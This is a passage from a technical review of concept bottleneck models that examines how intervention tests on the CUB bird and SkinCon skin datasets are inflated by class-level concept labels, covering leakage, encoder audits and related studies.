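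Intervention makes the problem worse. Shin and colleagues found that correcting the underparts reduces the error on white birds only when the value entered is "black", which is false for the bird in the picture. The usual simulation enters "black" because it copies the value from the species' list. On these images, the simulated correction therefore reduces the error, whereas a person who looked at the photograph and entered "white" would push the prediction away from the right answer.

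Shin and colleagues argue that this can make a model unfair. In their example, a model predicts people's occupations from photographs, race is one of its concepts, and most of the physicians in the data are white. Majority voting would then label every physician as white. The model could classify an Asian physician correctly only by predicting that the person is white, and a user who corrected that concept could cause the model to get the occupation wrong. They admit that the example may be somewhat exaggerated, but argue that the same thing can happen whenever a dataset contains sensitive attributes.

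They also object to intervening with the majority label, because a user doesn't have that label in practice and it would be unfair to impose it on someone it doesn't describe. This objection holds even if most class-level labels are correct. Labels that are right for 90% of a group can be wrong every time for the same 10%, and an average over all images doesn't show who those people are. Workers' random mistakes would instead be spread across everyone.

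The argument is strongest where a minority differs visibly and consistently from the majority, as the white terns do. It is weaker when a wing is hidden, because the majority label may well be true of the bird. A designer could keep a separate list for each plumage, as field guides do, but CUB doesn't record a bird's sex, age or season. Dropping the majority vote would lower species accuracy and change the effect of intervention. Shin and colleagues leave this trade-off between performance and fairness to future work.

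## How intervention gains change when labels vary within a species

If class-level labels give a model information that no observer could get from the photograph, intervention gains on CUB should shrink when labels vary from photograph to photograph. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the only CUB labels that vary this way also contain annotators' mistakes.

Let A_list be a model's accuracy after an intervention with class-level labels, and A_worker its accuracy after the same intervention with the labels a worker recorded for each photograph. Let A_true be the accuracy it would reach with labels from a careful observer of each photograph. Then

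A_list − A_worker = (A_list − A_true) + (A_true − A_worker).

The first bracket is the inflation that critics attribute to class-level labels. The second is the damage from the workers' errors. Without such careful labels, an experiment on CUB can measure at most the left-hand side.

### CUB with and without the majority vote

Shin and colleagues trained CUB models on voted labels and on the workers' own labels, and drew an intervention curve for each. With voted labels, the species error fell to 0% once they had overwritten every concept. Intervention made the models trained on the workers' own labels worse, and neither overwriting concepts in random order nor starting with the most uncertain ones ever reduced the error.

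The experiments also included an order that starts with the concepts whose predictions are furthest from the reference labels. Nobody could use this order in practice, because it requires knowing the labels in advance. Even with this advantage, it reduced the error less than it did with voted labels, and the error began to rise again after about ten concepts.

The vote therefore determines whether intervention helps at all in this setup, although the two curves come from different models. Without the vote, both the encoder and the label predictor trained on the workers' labels. Shin and colleagues also replaced the linear label predictor with a two-layer network of width 200 to fit more complex relationships, and searched again for the best training settings.

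The new label predictor is probably not the cause, and the labels are a more likely one. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that intervention worked better with a three-layer label predictor than with a linear one, although the two were about equally accurate before intervention. They could not explain the difference, but it suggests that a more flexible label predictor doesn't necessarily make intervention less effective.

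### What the workers' labels can predict on their own

Saralajew and colleagues measured how well a classifier can identify a species from the workers' labels alone. For each photograph, the classifier received the 112 recorded labels, coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent, and predicted one of the 200 species.

The three classifiers tested were logistic regression, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The neural network did best, classifying 37.5% of the test photographs correctly, and logistic regression did slightly worse than the other two. Since such different classifiers gave similar results, the labels probably limit accuracy more than the choice of classifier does.

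Saralajew and colleagues also set a label to 0 if the worker's certainty rating was below a threshold. Removing only the attributes that workers had marked as not observable left the best accuracy at 37.5%. Keeping only the labels rated "definitely" reduced accuracy to about 25%.

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the workers' labels contain a good deal of information about the species, though far less than the class-level labels. In Park and colleagues' noise experiments, a label predictor trained on class-level labels classified 99.8% of the birds correctly when it received those labels at test time. Saralajew and colleagues left class-level labels out of their own experiment because a classifier can look up which species each list belongs to.

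They describe 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict ceiling for a model that uses its concepts properly. The labels contain workers' mistakes, and an image model can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as a wing colour between brown and buff. The small training set is another reason for caution, because a classifier trained on more than about 24 photographs per species might learn to recognise typical patterns in the workers' mistakes.

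The gap of about 62 points between 37.5% and 99.8% shows how much better a species' list identifies the species than one worker's record does. The gap includes both bracketed terms of the equation above, so it can't be read as the inflation. If an expert birder labelled every test photograph, a classifier trained on such labels would probably score between the two figures, and its score would show how much of the gap comes from the workers' errors. The experiment also involves no encoder and no intervention, so it can't show the shape of the curve before the last concept is overwritten.

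It does help explain why intervention backfired without the vote. After full intervention, the label predictor of an independent model receives only the concept labels, as these classifiers do. A CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' labels classified 58.2% of the birds correctly before any intervention. If full intervention took such a model to 37.5% at best, its accuracy would fall by about 21 points. With class-level labels, the models of Park and colleagues gained about 25 points, from 74.3% to 99.8%. The comparison is only rough because the models have different encoders and training schemes, but the two effects are similar in size and opposite in direction.

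A model can do better with its own concept estimates than with the labels it was trained to predict. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept scores of the same CBM to 0 or 1 and fitted a new linear classifier to them. It classified 52.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 37.5% with the actual labels. One explanation is that the encoder averages over many workers' labels. If one worker in five misses a black wing, an encoder trained on many similar birds will still predict "black", while the label for a particular photograph may be wrong. The other explanation is leakage, since this CBM was trained jointly. In either case, replacing the scores with labels removes information that had helped the model.

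### Variation without labelling mistakes

Shin and colleagues also built synthetic data in which labels vary within a class but are never wrong. Any loss of accuracy on this data therefore comes from the variation, not from labeling errors.

Their data have 100 classes with 100 examples each, and 100 concepts, about 80% of which are absent for a typical class, as in CUB. The classes come in pairs that differ on only two concepts. Each input is a random linear mixture of the concept values plus noise. To create variation within classes, the researchers reverse each concept value of each example with probability d and generate the input from the resulting values. An example labeled "present" for a concept therefore really has it, even if its class usually lacks it.

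As d increased, the error rose both before intervention and after full intervention, and intervention became less effective. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to distinguish the classes.

A short calculation shows that part of the error is unavoidable. Take two paired classes, which differ on two concepts. If both values are reversed, the example looks exactly like a typical member of the other class. If one is reversed, it fits both classes equally well, and the best guess is wrong half the time. The chance of an error is therefore at least

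d² + ½ · 2d(1 − d) = d.

With d = 10%, a model with a flawless encoder and the best possible label predictor would still misclassify at least 10% of the examples after full intervention. With d = 30%, the highest level of variation that Shin and colleagues describe as extreme, it would misclassify at least 30%.

A majority vote would remove this error, because when d is well below one half, the vote would almost always recover the typical values of each class. But those values would be false for many examples, so the gain would be entirely spurious. The lower accuracy without the vote is the correct result, because some examples look like members of the other class.

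The penalty is large here because the paired classes differ on few concepts. It would be much smaller for species that differ on many attributes, so the synthetic results can't be used to estimate the penalty on CUB. The knee X-rays also show that intervention can still produce gains when labels vary.

### Zero error on birds, 29% on skin disease

The contrast between 0% on CUB and about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs, is the one that Shin and colleagues use to motivate their synthetic experiments. Both figures are errors after full intervention. In SkinCon, experts labelled each photograph separately, so two malignant lesions can have different concepts. The datasets also differ in most other respects:

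| | CUB | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11,788 | 3,230 |
| Classes | 200 species | benign or malignant |
| Concepts used | 112 | 22 |
| Concept labels | one list per species | one set per photograph |
| Error measure | share of photographs misclassified | average of the error rates of the two classes |
| Error from random guessing | 99.5% | 50% |
| Error after full intervention | 0% | about 29% |

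Shin and colleagues average the error rates of the two classes on SkinCon because 87% of the photographs belong to one class. A model that always chose that class would have an ordinary error of 13% but an average per-class error of 50%. An error of 29% is therefore much closer to guessing on SkinCon than it would be on CUB, where guessing gives an error of 99.5%.

The classification task should require less information than CUB's, because an 87/13 split leaves H₂(0.13) ≈ 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the class, compared with 7.64 bits for the species of a CUB bird. Twenty-two yes-or-no labels could easily provide that much information if they were closely tied to the diagnosis. Evidently they aren't, so the small number of concepts can't be the whole explanation.

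One reason may be that the list omits visual signs that matter for the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts alone, using synthetic data in which every member of a class has the same labels. When they hid half of the concepts from the model, the error after full intervention was about 13%, compared with 0% when they hid none. On SkinCon, missing concepts and variation within classes occur together, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to the 29%.

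The training scheme mattered too. On SkinCon, intervention increased the error of sequential and joint models, in whatever order the researchers intervened on the concepts. They suspect that the 22 concepts are too limited and that these models had relied on leakage, which the intervention removed.

Taking a majority vote on each concept label within each of the two classes would hide both problems. If the two resulting lists differed on even one concept, the error after full intervention could fall from 29% to 0%, even though no doctor could diagnose any better from the concepts.

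### Image-level corrections in models with a side channel

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues intervene on CUB without the majority vote and examine what happens at every step. They describe the 312 CUB attributes as image-level, and their appendix confirms that each correction copies the image-level value.

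Their models are hybrid CBMs. The label predictor receives the concept scores and a side channel, a vector of 32 numbers that the model computes from the image and that have no assigned meaning. An intervention changes the concept scores but not the side channel. The image features come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and every part the researchers trained on top of it is linear.

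Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 attributes and trained three models on each set. The first had no special training for interventions. For the second, they added a loss that measures the error after all 50 concepts have been corrected. For the third, they also added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increased the loss. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, using the same orders for all the models.

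Harm here means the increase in test loss relative to no intervention. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct species. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct species therefore fell by about 2%, since e^−0.0198 ≈ 0.98. Accuracy did not necessarily fall by two percentage points.

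Training for full correction turned the average harm at the end point into a tiny benefit (loss changed by −0.0019). But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through at least one state worse than no intervention. The additional penalty reduced this share to 51.4%. Before any correction, each of the three kinds of model classified about 78% of the birds correctly.

The 91.2% is weak evidence of serious harm, because an order counts as harmful if the loss exceeds its starting value by more than 10⁻⁸ at any intermediate step. If each of the 50 corrections changed the loss by a fixed amount and the changes summed to exactly zero, 49 out of 50 random orders, or 98%, would pass through a state worse than the start, however small the individual changes were. A high share is therefore to be expected when corrections make almost no difference overall. The largest harm found along the way averaged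 only 0.0054, or about half a percent of the probability.

Fifty corrections with image-level labels left the loss almost unchanged, even in models trained for this situation. With class-level labels, accuracy on CUB usually approaches 100% as concepts are corrected. The two results are not directly comparable, because a hybrid model's side channel already gives the label predictor a lot of information about the species, so the model depends less on its concepts than an ordinary CBM does.

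### Incomplete concepts as an explanation for the harm

Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to incomplete concept sets, which lack some of the information needed to determine the class. They are responding to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that accurate models therefore need some leakage. On this view, leakage is benign if the side channel keeps the class information that is in the image but missing from the concepts (sufficiency), and if the information about each concept stays in that concept's own representation (localisation). Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training for full correction to encourage this.

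Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions do not rule out harm. In their example, a known concept C and an unknown factor U are each 0 or 1, and the target is Y = C + bU with b > 1. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel contains only whether U differs from the encoder's estimate of C, and the label predictor recovers U by combining this with the estimate.

Suppose that C and U are both 1 but the encoder estimates C as 0. The side channel carries the value "different", so the label predictor decodes U as 1 and outputs b. The true value is 1 + b, so the error is 1. If a user then corrects C to 1, the side channel still carries "different", so the label predictor decodes U as 0 and outputs 1, and the error grows to b. Across all cases, the expected squared error rises from p to b²p. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds more closely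 as p approaches zero, but a large enough b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

The theorem shows that such harm is possible, not that it is common. For evidence on real images, Verghese and colleagues calculated an incompleteness score for each set of 50 attributes. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the recorded labels and divided its cross-entropy by that of a classifier that uses only species frequencies. The scores ranged from 0.597 to 0.863, so the labels removed only 14% to 40% of the initial 7.64 bits of uncertainty, or roughly one to three bits.

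Less complete sets showed more harm, but the association was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in the harm from full correction and 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful orders.

A set of attributes can score as incomplete either because it lacks an important attribute or because workers recorded the attributes badly. With class-level labels, the same 50 attributes would look far more complete for the same birds. In a simulation with exact concept values, which has no recording errors, full correction did more harm the more the class depended on concepts the model was not given. Missing concepts can therefore cause harm by themselves, but the CUB results do not separate their effect from that of the workers' mistakes.

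### One model with two sets of replacement labels

The most direct measurement would plot the intervention curve twice for the same trained model and test photographs, once with class-level labels and once with the workers' labels. None of these studies did this. Shin and colleagues trained separate models, Verghese and colleagues used only image-level labels, and Saralajew and colleagues compared the same models with both sets of labels but measured only concept accuracy. Someone may have published the comparison elsewhere.

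Collins and colleagues came closest. They converted each worker's label and certainty rating into a probability instead of a zero or one. They intervened on CEMs with the probabilities for the individual photograph or with their average over all photographs of the species. The average is also a class-level label. It may identify the species even better than a list of zeros and ones, because an attribute that workers saw in 70% of the photographs gets a different value from one they saw in 90%.

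Accuracy was "markedly higher" with the species averages, but Collins and colleagues plot the difference without giving a number. They made the difference large on purpose by assuming that a worker who was unsure about a group of attributes was unsure about every option in it. Their description suggests that the model stayed the same while the labels changed, though they do not say so outright.

In another experiment, Collins and colleagues changed only the labels used at test time. The CEMs had trained on species averages, and the corrections now came from the 89 people who had assigned probabilities to the attributes of individual photographs. The order of corrections came from a method that uses the correct species to pick the most helpful correction each time. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last few corrections, often those about the colour of the upperparts, reduced it.

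As Shin and colleagues also found, labels for individual photographs helped less than is assumed in the usual test. But the photographs were unusually difficult for the models, and the new answers came from different people using a different interface, so the drop could reflect these differences as well as the loss of class-level information.

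## How a model that reads the species can pass the test

Intervention with class-level labels can be evidence of reliance only if a model without reliance would produce a different curve. The lookup model recognises the species and copies its list of attributes, so it doesn't need visual evidence for any of the concepts. Yet on CUB it would produce a rising curve much like published ones.

### Full intervention leaves the encoder out

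In a strict bottleneck, full intervention leaves only f(c), so the encoder can't affect the final accuracy. For example, full intervention raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' clean-label model from 74.3% to 99.8%. Suppose we replace its encoder with one that outputs the same 112 scores for every photograph. Accuracy before intervention drops to about 0.5%, but accuracy after full intervention is still 99.8%, so the useless encoder increases the gain from 25 points to 99.

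Some summaries of the curve therefore favour bad encoders. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* proposes a score that averages the change in accuracy per corrected group. If I(m) is the accuracy after correcting m of n groups, the score is

(1/n) Σₘ [I(m) − I(m−1)] = (I(n) − I(0))/n.

With 28 groups, the working encoder would score 0.9 points per group and the useless one 3.5. The paper's other score, average accuracy over the whole curve, doesn't have this defect, because a useless encoder also lowers the early part of the curve.

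Real models show the same insensitivity at the end point. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five joint CBMs on CUB that differed only in their random seed. One had a weaker encoder and classified 67.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for the other four. When given the class-level concept labels directly, the five label predictors averaged 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The model with the weaker encoder would therefore reach about the same accuracy as the others once all its concept predictions were replaced with those labels.

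An encoder can even fail on the concepts that determine the class. In the robot benchmark of *Measuring What Matters*, the detector of one probabilistic CBM was at chance on two of the three concepts that the label depends on, because both are hard to recognise in the image. A plain CBM trained on the same images probably can't recognise them well either. Yet its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2% when a perfect source corrected at most one concept per robot, and to 97.3% when the source corrected all of them. The corrections helped because they supplied information that the encoder had missed.

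The argument applies only to strict bottlenecks. When a researcher corrects a concept in a CEM, the model switches between a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, both computed from the image, so f receives information from the image even after full intervention. This extra information may contribute to a high end point, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Why the curve also rises before the end

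Before the end point, corrections also help an encoder that copies the species' list. Whenever it mistakes one species for another, it outputs the wrong list, and each correction replaces part of that list with the corresponding part of the right one.

A small calculation gives the shape of the curve. Suppose the encoder recognises 76% of the birds, as the independent model of Koh and colleagues did. When it is wrong, the two species differ in 8 of the 28 groups, with two concepts in each, such as brown instead of grey. Let f choose the species with the closest row. It switches to the right species once more than half of the eight groups are correct, and guesses when exactly half are. If the researcher corrects m groups in random order, the chance of recovering a misidentified bird is

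½h(4) + Σₓ₌₅⁸ h(x), where h(x) = C(8, x) · C(20, m − x) / C(28, m).

Accuracy rises from 76% to 77% after seven groups, 88% after 14, 99% after 21 and 100% after all 28, provided no third species comes closer along the way. The made-up encoder's error halves after 14 groups, close to the 11 that Shin and colleagues needed to halve the error of their real model.

With this kind of f, the curve can't fall whatever the encoder does, whether it detects black wings, copies species lists or outputs random zeros and ones. Let D(r) be the number of concepts on which the current vector differs from the row of species r, and let y be the true species. The lead of y over a rival r is D(r) − D(y). Correcting a wrong concept lowers D(y) by one and D(r) by at most one, so the lead never shrinks and a correct prediction stays correct.

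With a linear f, correcting concept j changes the true species' lead over a rival by (w_yj − w_rj)(cⱼ − ĉⱼ), which can be negative if both species have the attribute but f weights it more heavily for the rival. Individual corrections can therefore do harm, but a label predictor trained to separate the species' lists should usually move towards the right species as its input list becomes more correct.

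Intervention therefore mainly tests how the label predictor responds to the concepts, which *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) calls "the other side of the bottleneck".

### How much of the species is in the scores

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence about the encoder on CUB, but it tests the precondition for intervention rather than intervention itself.

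The audit begins with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the species from part of a finished model. If a probe on the concept scores is less accurate than the model itself, the model may be using information that the scores don't contain. The researchers fitted probes to the scores, to the scores rounded to 0 or 1 and, for the CEM, to the internal vectors:

| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
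|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With class-level labels, the CEM is about seven points more accurate than the probe on its scores. The probe on its vectors closes most of that gap, so the information missing from the scores appears to be in the vectors, where a user who reads only the scores can't see it. With per-image labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores.

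The plain CBM has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. In a strict bottleneck, f predicts only from the scores, so the gap must come from the probe, which was fitted afterwards, while f trained together with the encoder. Saralajew and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of some dependence on other pathways, but acknowledge that this difference in training may explain part of it. Some of the CEM's seven points could have the same cause.

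Rounding the scores to zero or one is more informative about the intervention test. It lowers the probes' accuracy by less than one point with class-level labels, but with per-image labels the drop is 13 points for the CEM and five for the CBM. The scores of models trained on class-level labels therefore keep nearly all their information about the species when reduced to zeros and ones, as a species code would. Probes would give the same result if the encoder correctly detected the attributes on each species' list, so this result alone doesn't show what the encoder detected in the image.

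### Restricting the encoder to small patches

To find out where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score can depend on. Their encoder computes features at every location (u, v) of the photograph and compares them with a learned vector pᵢ for concept i. The score is the best match anywhere in the image:

sᵢ(x) = maxᵤ,ᵥ cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ).

With an ordinary ResNet50 network, each location's features can depend on most or all of the image. With BagNet, a network built from small patches, they depend only on a square of fixed size. For BagNet-33 the square is 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image. A probe on the scores then makes the species prediction, so it can't bypass them. All of these encoders trained on class-level labels:

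| Encoder | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33 | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 cuts species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond a local patch.

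But part of the loss comes from removing legitimate evidence. A patch 33 pixels wide may not contain a whole wing, so the encoder can't judge its shape or pattern. With the smallest patches, concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% that always predicting "absent" would achieve. The researchers acknowledge that small patches can remove legitimate evidence and that changing the network may alter more than its field of view. They present the comparison as evidence about the mechanism rather than an exact breakdown of where accuracy comes from.

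They also point out that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that classifiers reach from the workers' labels. I don't think this match means much, because the BagNet encoder was trained on class-level labels, which can identify nearly every bird. The same encoder trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%.

Joint training is another way that species information can enter the encoder's scores, even when the architecture keeps each score local. In the last row of the table, where the species loss also trained the BagNet-33 encoder, species accuracy rose by 12 points and concept accuracy fell by 20. The encoder still saw only small patches, but its scores had moved towards whatever separates the species.

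A further route runs through the overall size of the features. In a standard CBM, the score for a concept is a dot product,

wᵢ · g(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ,

where g(x) here stands for the image features. A photograph with a large feature norm ‖g(x)‖ can push many scores to their extremes at once, and in one model the norm had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of such concepts. When the researchers fixed both norms at 1, species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy hardly moved (82.8% to 81.6%). Fixing the norms also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may make them harder for f to use, so the collapse needn't be entirely a loss of hidden information.

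### Body concepts that don't depend on the body

Because a BagNet-33 score comes from one patch, Saralajew and colleagues could trace it back to that patch and check whether it lay near the right part of the bird. They counted a score as well placed if its peak was within about 34 pixels of the part's marked position. They included only concepts that were present, that the worker had rated at least "probably", and that the model had predicted, and only where the part was visible. That left about 68,000 image–concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on per-image labels. The share of well-placed peaks was:

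| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Class-level labels give every image of a species the same concept labels, so training rewards the encoder for predicting every concept from whichever patch best identifies the species. A bird's head is especially distinctive, so the score for "belly color: white" can come from the face. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because two birds of the same species can have different belly labels, but the encoder still locates tail and leg concepts poorly.

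The low figures for body and wing show that the peaks are in the wrong place, but not that they are on the head. To show that they are on the head, Saralajew and colleagues rely partly on pictures of the highest-scoring patches for selected concepts, which often show heads. A second comparison gives weaker support. They took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and measured how often a concept's peak was closer to its own part than to the other part. This happened in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where guessing would give 50%. So even per-image labels didn't teach the encoder to separate neighbouring parts well.

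The researchers then blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how far its score fell. A grounded score should fall more than when they blur a random area:

| Model, trained on class-level labels | Score range | Drop when own part is blurred | Excess over blurring a random area | Species prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 encoder | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 29.1% |
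| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

Blurring the head lowered the BagNet model's scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring any other part lowered that part's scores by 0.135.

The CEM's concept scores barely moved even when its species prediction changed. If someone covers the wing in a photograph of a crow, the CEM may predict a different species while still giving "black wings" nearly the same score. A user could not tell from the scores why the prediction changed.

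The CEM may respond to the blurred part more than the table suggests, because its scores are probabilities, which hardly move near 0 or 1. If the underlying logit fell from 6 to 4, the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982. But an earlier study that used accuracy instead of scores also suggests a weak response. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025) tested whether concept predictions depend on the right region of the image. According to Saralajew and colleagues, its masking experiments on CUB changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked region was relevant.

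On the synthetic birds of Bader and colleagues, standard CBMs often predicted an attribute that was no longer in the picture. Together with the results above, this makes it likely that CUB encoders partly infer attributes from the species. How much they do so probably differs a lot between models, and none of the audit's tests measures how much this inference affects a given intervention curve.

### Encoders that can be swapped

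Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reached a more favourable conclusion about CUB by swapping parts between models. If an encoder and its label predictor have learned a meaning for a concept such as "black wing" that other models don't share, the encoder should fail when paired with another model's label predictor. They define the swap drop as the accuracy of a model's original encoder and label predictor minus the accuracy after the encoder is replaced.

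For their five joint CBMs, accuracy was 70.7% with the original pairs of encoder and label predictor and 70.2% with the 20 mixed pairs, a drop of 0.49 points. The weak encoder did badly with every label predictor and the good encoders did well with every one, so accuracy depended on the encoder and hardly at all on whether the label predictor had been trained with it.

They checked on synthetic images of coloured shapes that the test can detect a private code. The task had ten concepts and five classes, and they varied the weight λ of the concept loss in joint training:

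| Weight of concept loss | Original pairs | Mixed pairs | Concept accuracy | Label predictor given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

With little concept supervision, accuracy stayed almost perfect on the original pairs but fell to chance on the mixed pairs. The last column shows what full intervention would give, so an intervention test would catch this failure too.

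On CUB, however, class-level labels give all encoders the same attribute list for each species. Five encoders that recognise the species and output its list would be as interchangeable as five that detect attributes from wings and beaks, because any label predictor trained on those lists could use the output of any of them. The swapping study rules out large private codes in these models, but it doesn't separate attribute detection from species recognition.

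Concept accuracy doesn't distinguish the five encoders from a lookup model either. The encoders agreed with the class-level labels on 95.7% of the values. A lookup model with the same species accuracy would score 1 − 0.293 · 16/112, or 95.8%, if each species it wrongly picked differed from the correct one on 16 of the 112 concepts.

One of the study's own examples looks more like species recognition. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, all five encoders were almost certain of black wings. They disagreed about two other concepts:

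| Concept | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Encoder 4 | Encoder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| All-purpose bill | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use the example to show how uncertainty about leg colour can lead to a wrong species, here the shiny cowbird. The two rows change together, even though legs and bills are different parts of the bird and seeing one should not settle the other. We would expect this pattern if each encoder was choosing between two species' lists. This is a single photograph, chosen because the encoders disagreed, so it can only suggest what to look for in the rest of the data.

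The study also proposes training one encoder with several label predictors, so that the encoder doesn't learn a code that only one predictor can use. On the synthetic task with λ = 0.1, this raised the accuracy of mixed pairs from 26.1% to 48.6%. It doesn't prevent the encoder from learning a species code, because that code is equally useful to every label predictor.

### From a steady rise to low leakage

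*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty to CBM training that is meant to limit how much information about the image reaches the concepts. It finds that the penalised models gain accuracy with every corrected group, and takes this "smooth ascent" as a sign of minimal leakage. The results above call that inference into question.

But its CUB labels are the usual majority votes, and with those labels almost any encoder tends to produce a steady rise, as long as f can use the inserted values.

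Ordinary soft joint CBMs had pronounced dips in the middle of their curves, and the penalised versions did not. Both were corrected with the same labels, so something other than the labels must explain the difference. Leakage is one candidate, and sensitivity to unfamiliar values is another. Koh and colleagues found that joint models often respond badly to inserted values that don't resemble the scores they trained on. The penalised models add random noise to their concept scores during training, which may make f more robust to such values.

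The paper's averages are also hard to reconcile with a steady rise in accuracy. One penalised soft joint model classified 72.7% of the CUB birds correctly before intervention. If its accuracy never fell below that starting point, the average would be at least 72.7%, but the paper reports 65.6. The two figures may come from differently trained models.

The inference doesn't rest on the curves alone. The paper also reports the Oracle Impurity Score, which asks how well each concept score predicts the other concepts, compared with how well the reference labels predict one another. If π(A, B) is the matrix of AUC values for predicting each column of B from each column of A, the score for k concepts is

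(2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Lower is better, and the penalty reduced the score of the soft joint CBM from 4.7 to 2.0. This is better evidence of reduced leakage than the curve is.

But a perfect species recogniser that copied each species' list of concept labels would have ĉ = c and therefore an impurity of exactly zero. It would also pass under two of the usual definitions of leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga summarises. A concept representation Ĉᵢ leaks information about the task if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), and about another concept j if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The copied list satisfies neither inequality, because it contains exactly the same information as the labels. So even a sound demonstration of low leakage on CUB would not show whether the model had used the wing in the image.

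The penalty is supposed to limit the information that the concepts carry about the image, but for the soft joint CBM it increased the estimated amount. The paper argues that the extra information is relevant to the task and that ordinary CBMs compress too much. On CUB, any cue to the species is relevant to the task.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a different kind of intervention. Its models turn an image into a caption and predict the class from the text. In a test of "faithfulness via human intervention", a program adds the correct class's top-ranked concept to the captions of images from the 20 most misclassified classes. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, including from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs. This is good evidence that the text classifier responds to the added words. But the program picks those words from the true class without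 checking the photograph, so the result doesn't show that the captions describe what is visible, or that a person who didn't know the flower could have made the same correction.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero. The image then contains information about the class that a model restricted to the concepts cannot use.

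The main example uses CUB-Incomplete, with 22 concepts. An independent CBM was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid CBM with a side channel of 500 numbers was right 73.3% of the time. The hybrid's training included an extra loss on the species prediction after full correction,

L_int = E[ Lʸ( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ],

where g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after every concept has been set to its reference label. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the hybrid had a larger area under its intervention curve.

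Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the concepts with the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, the hybrid and the independent CBM had 4.31 of the five in common, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs with different random seeds. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why a hybrid that weighs the concepts in nearly the same way as the independent CBM shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does.

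This is a strong argument against rejecting a model merely because information bypasses its concepts. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

The reply is weaker for the standard benchmark, CUB. As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, CUB is complete by construction when all 112 class-level labels are used, so leakage has no missing information to supply. Saralajew and colleagues nevertheless call CUB incomplete. Both descriptions are defensible, because each species' list of attributes identifies it, but the attributes that workers recorded for individual photographs do not.

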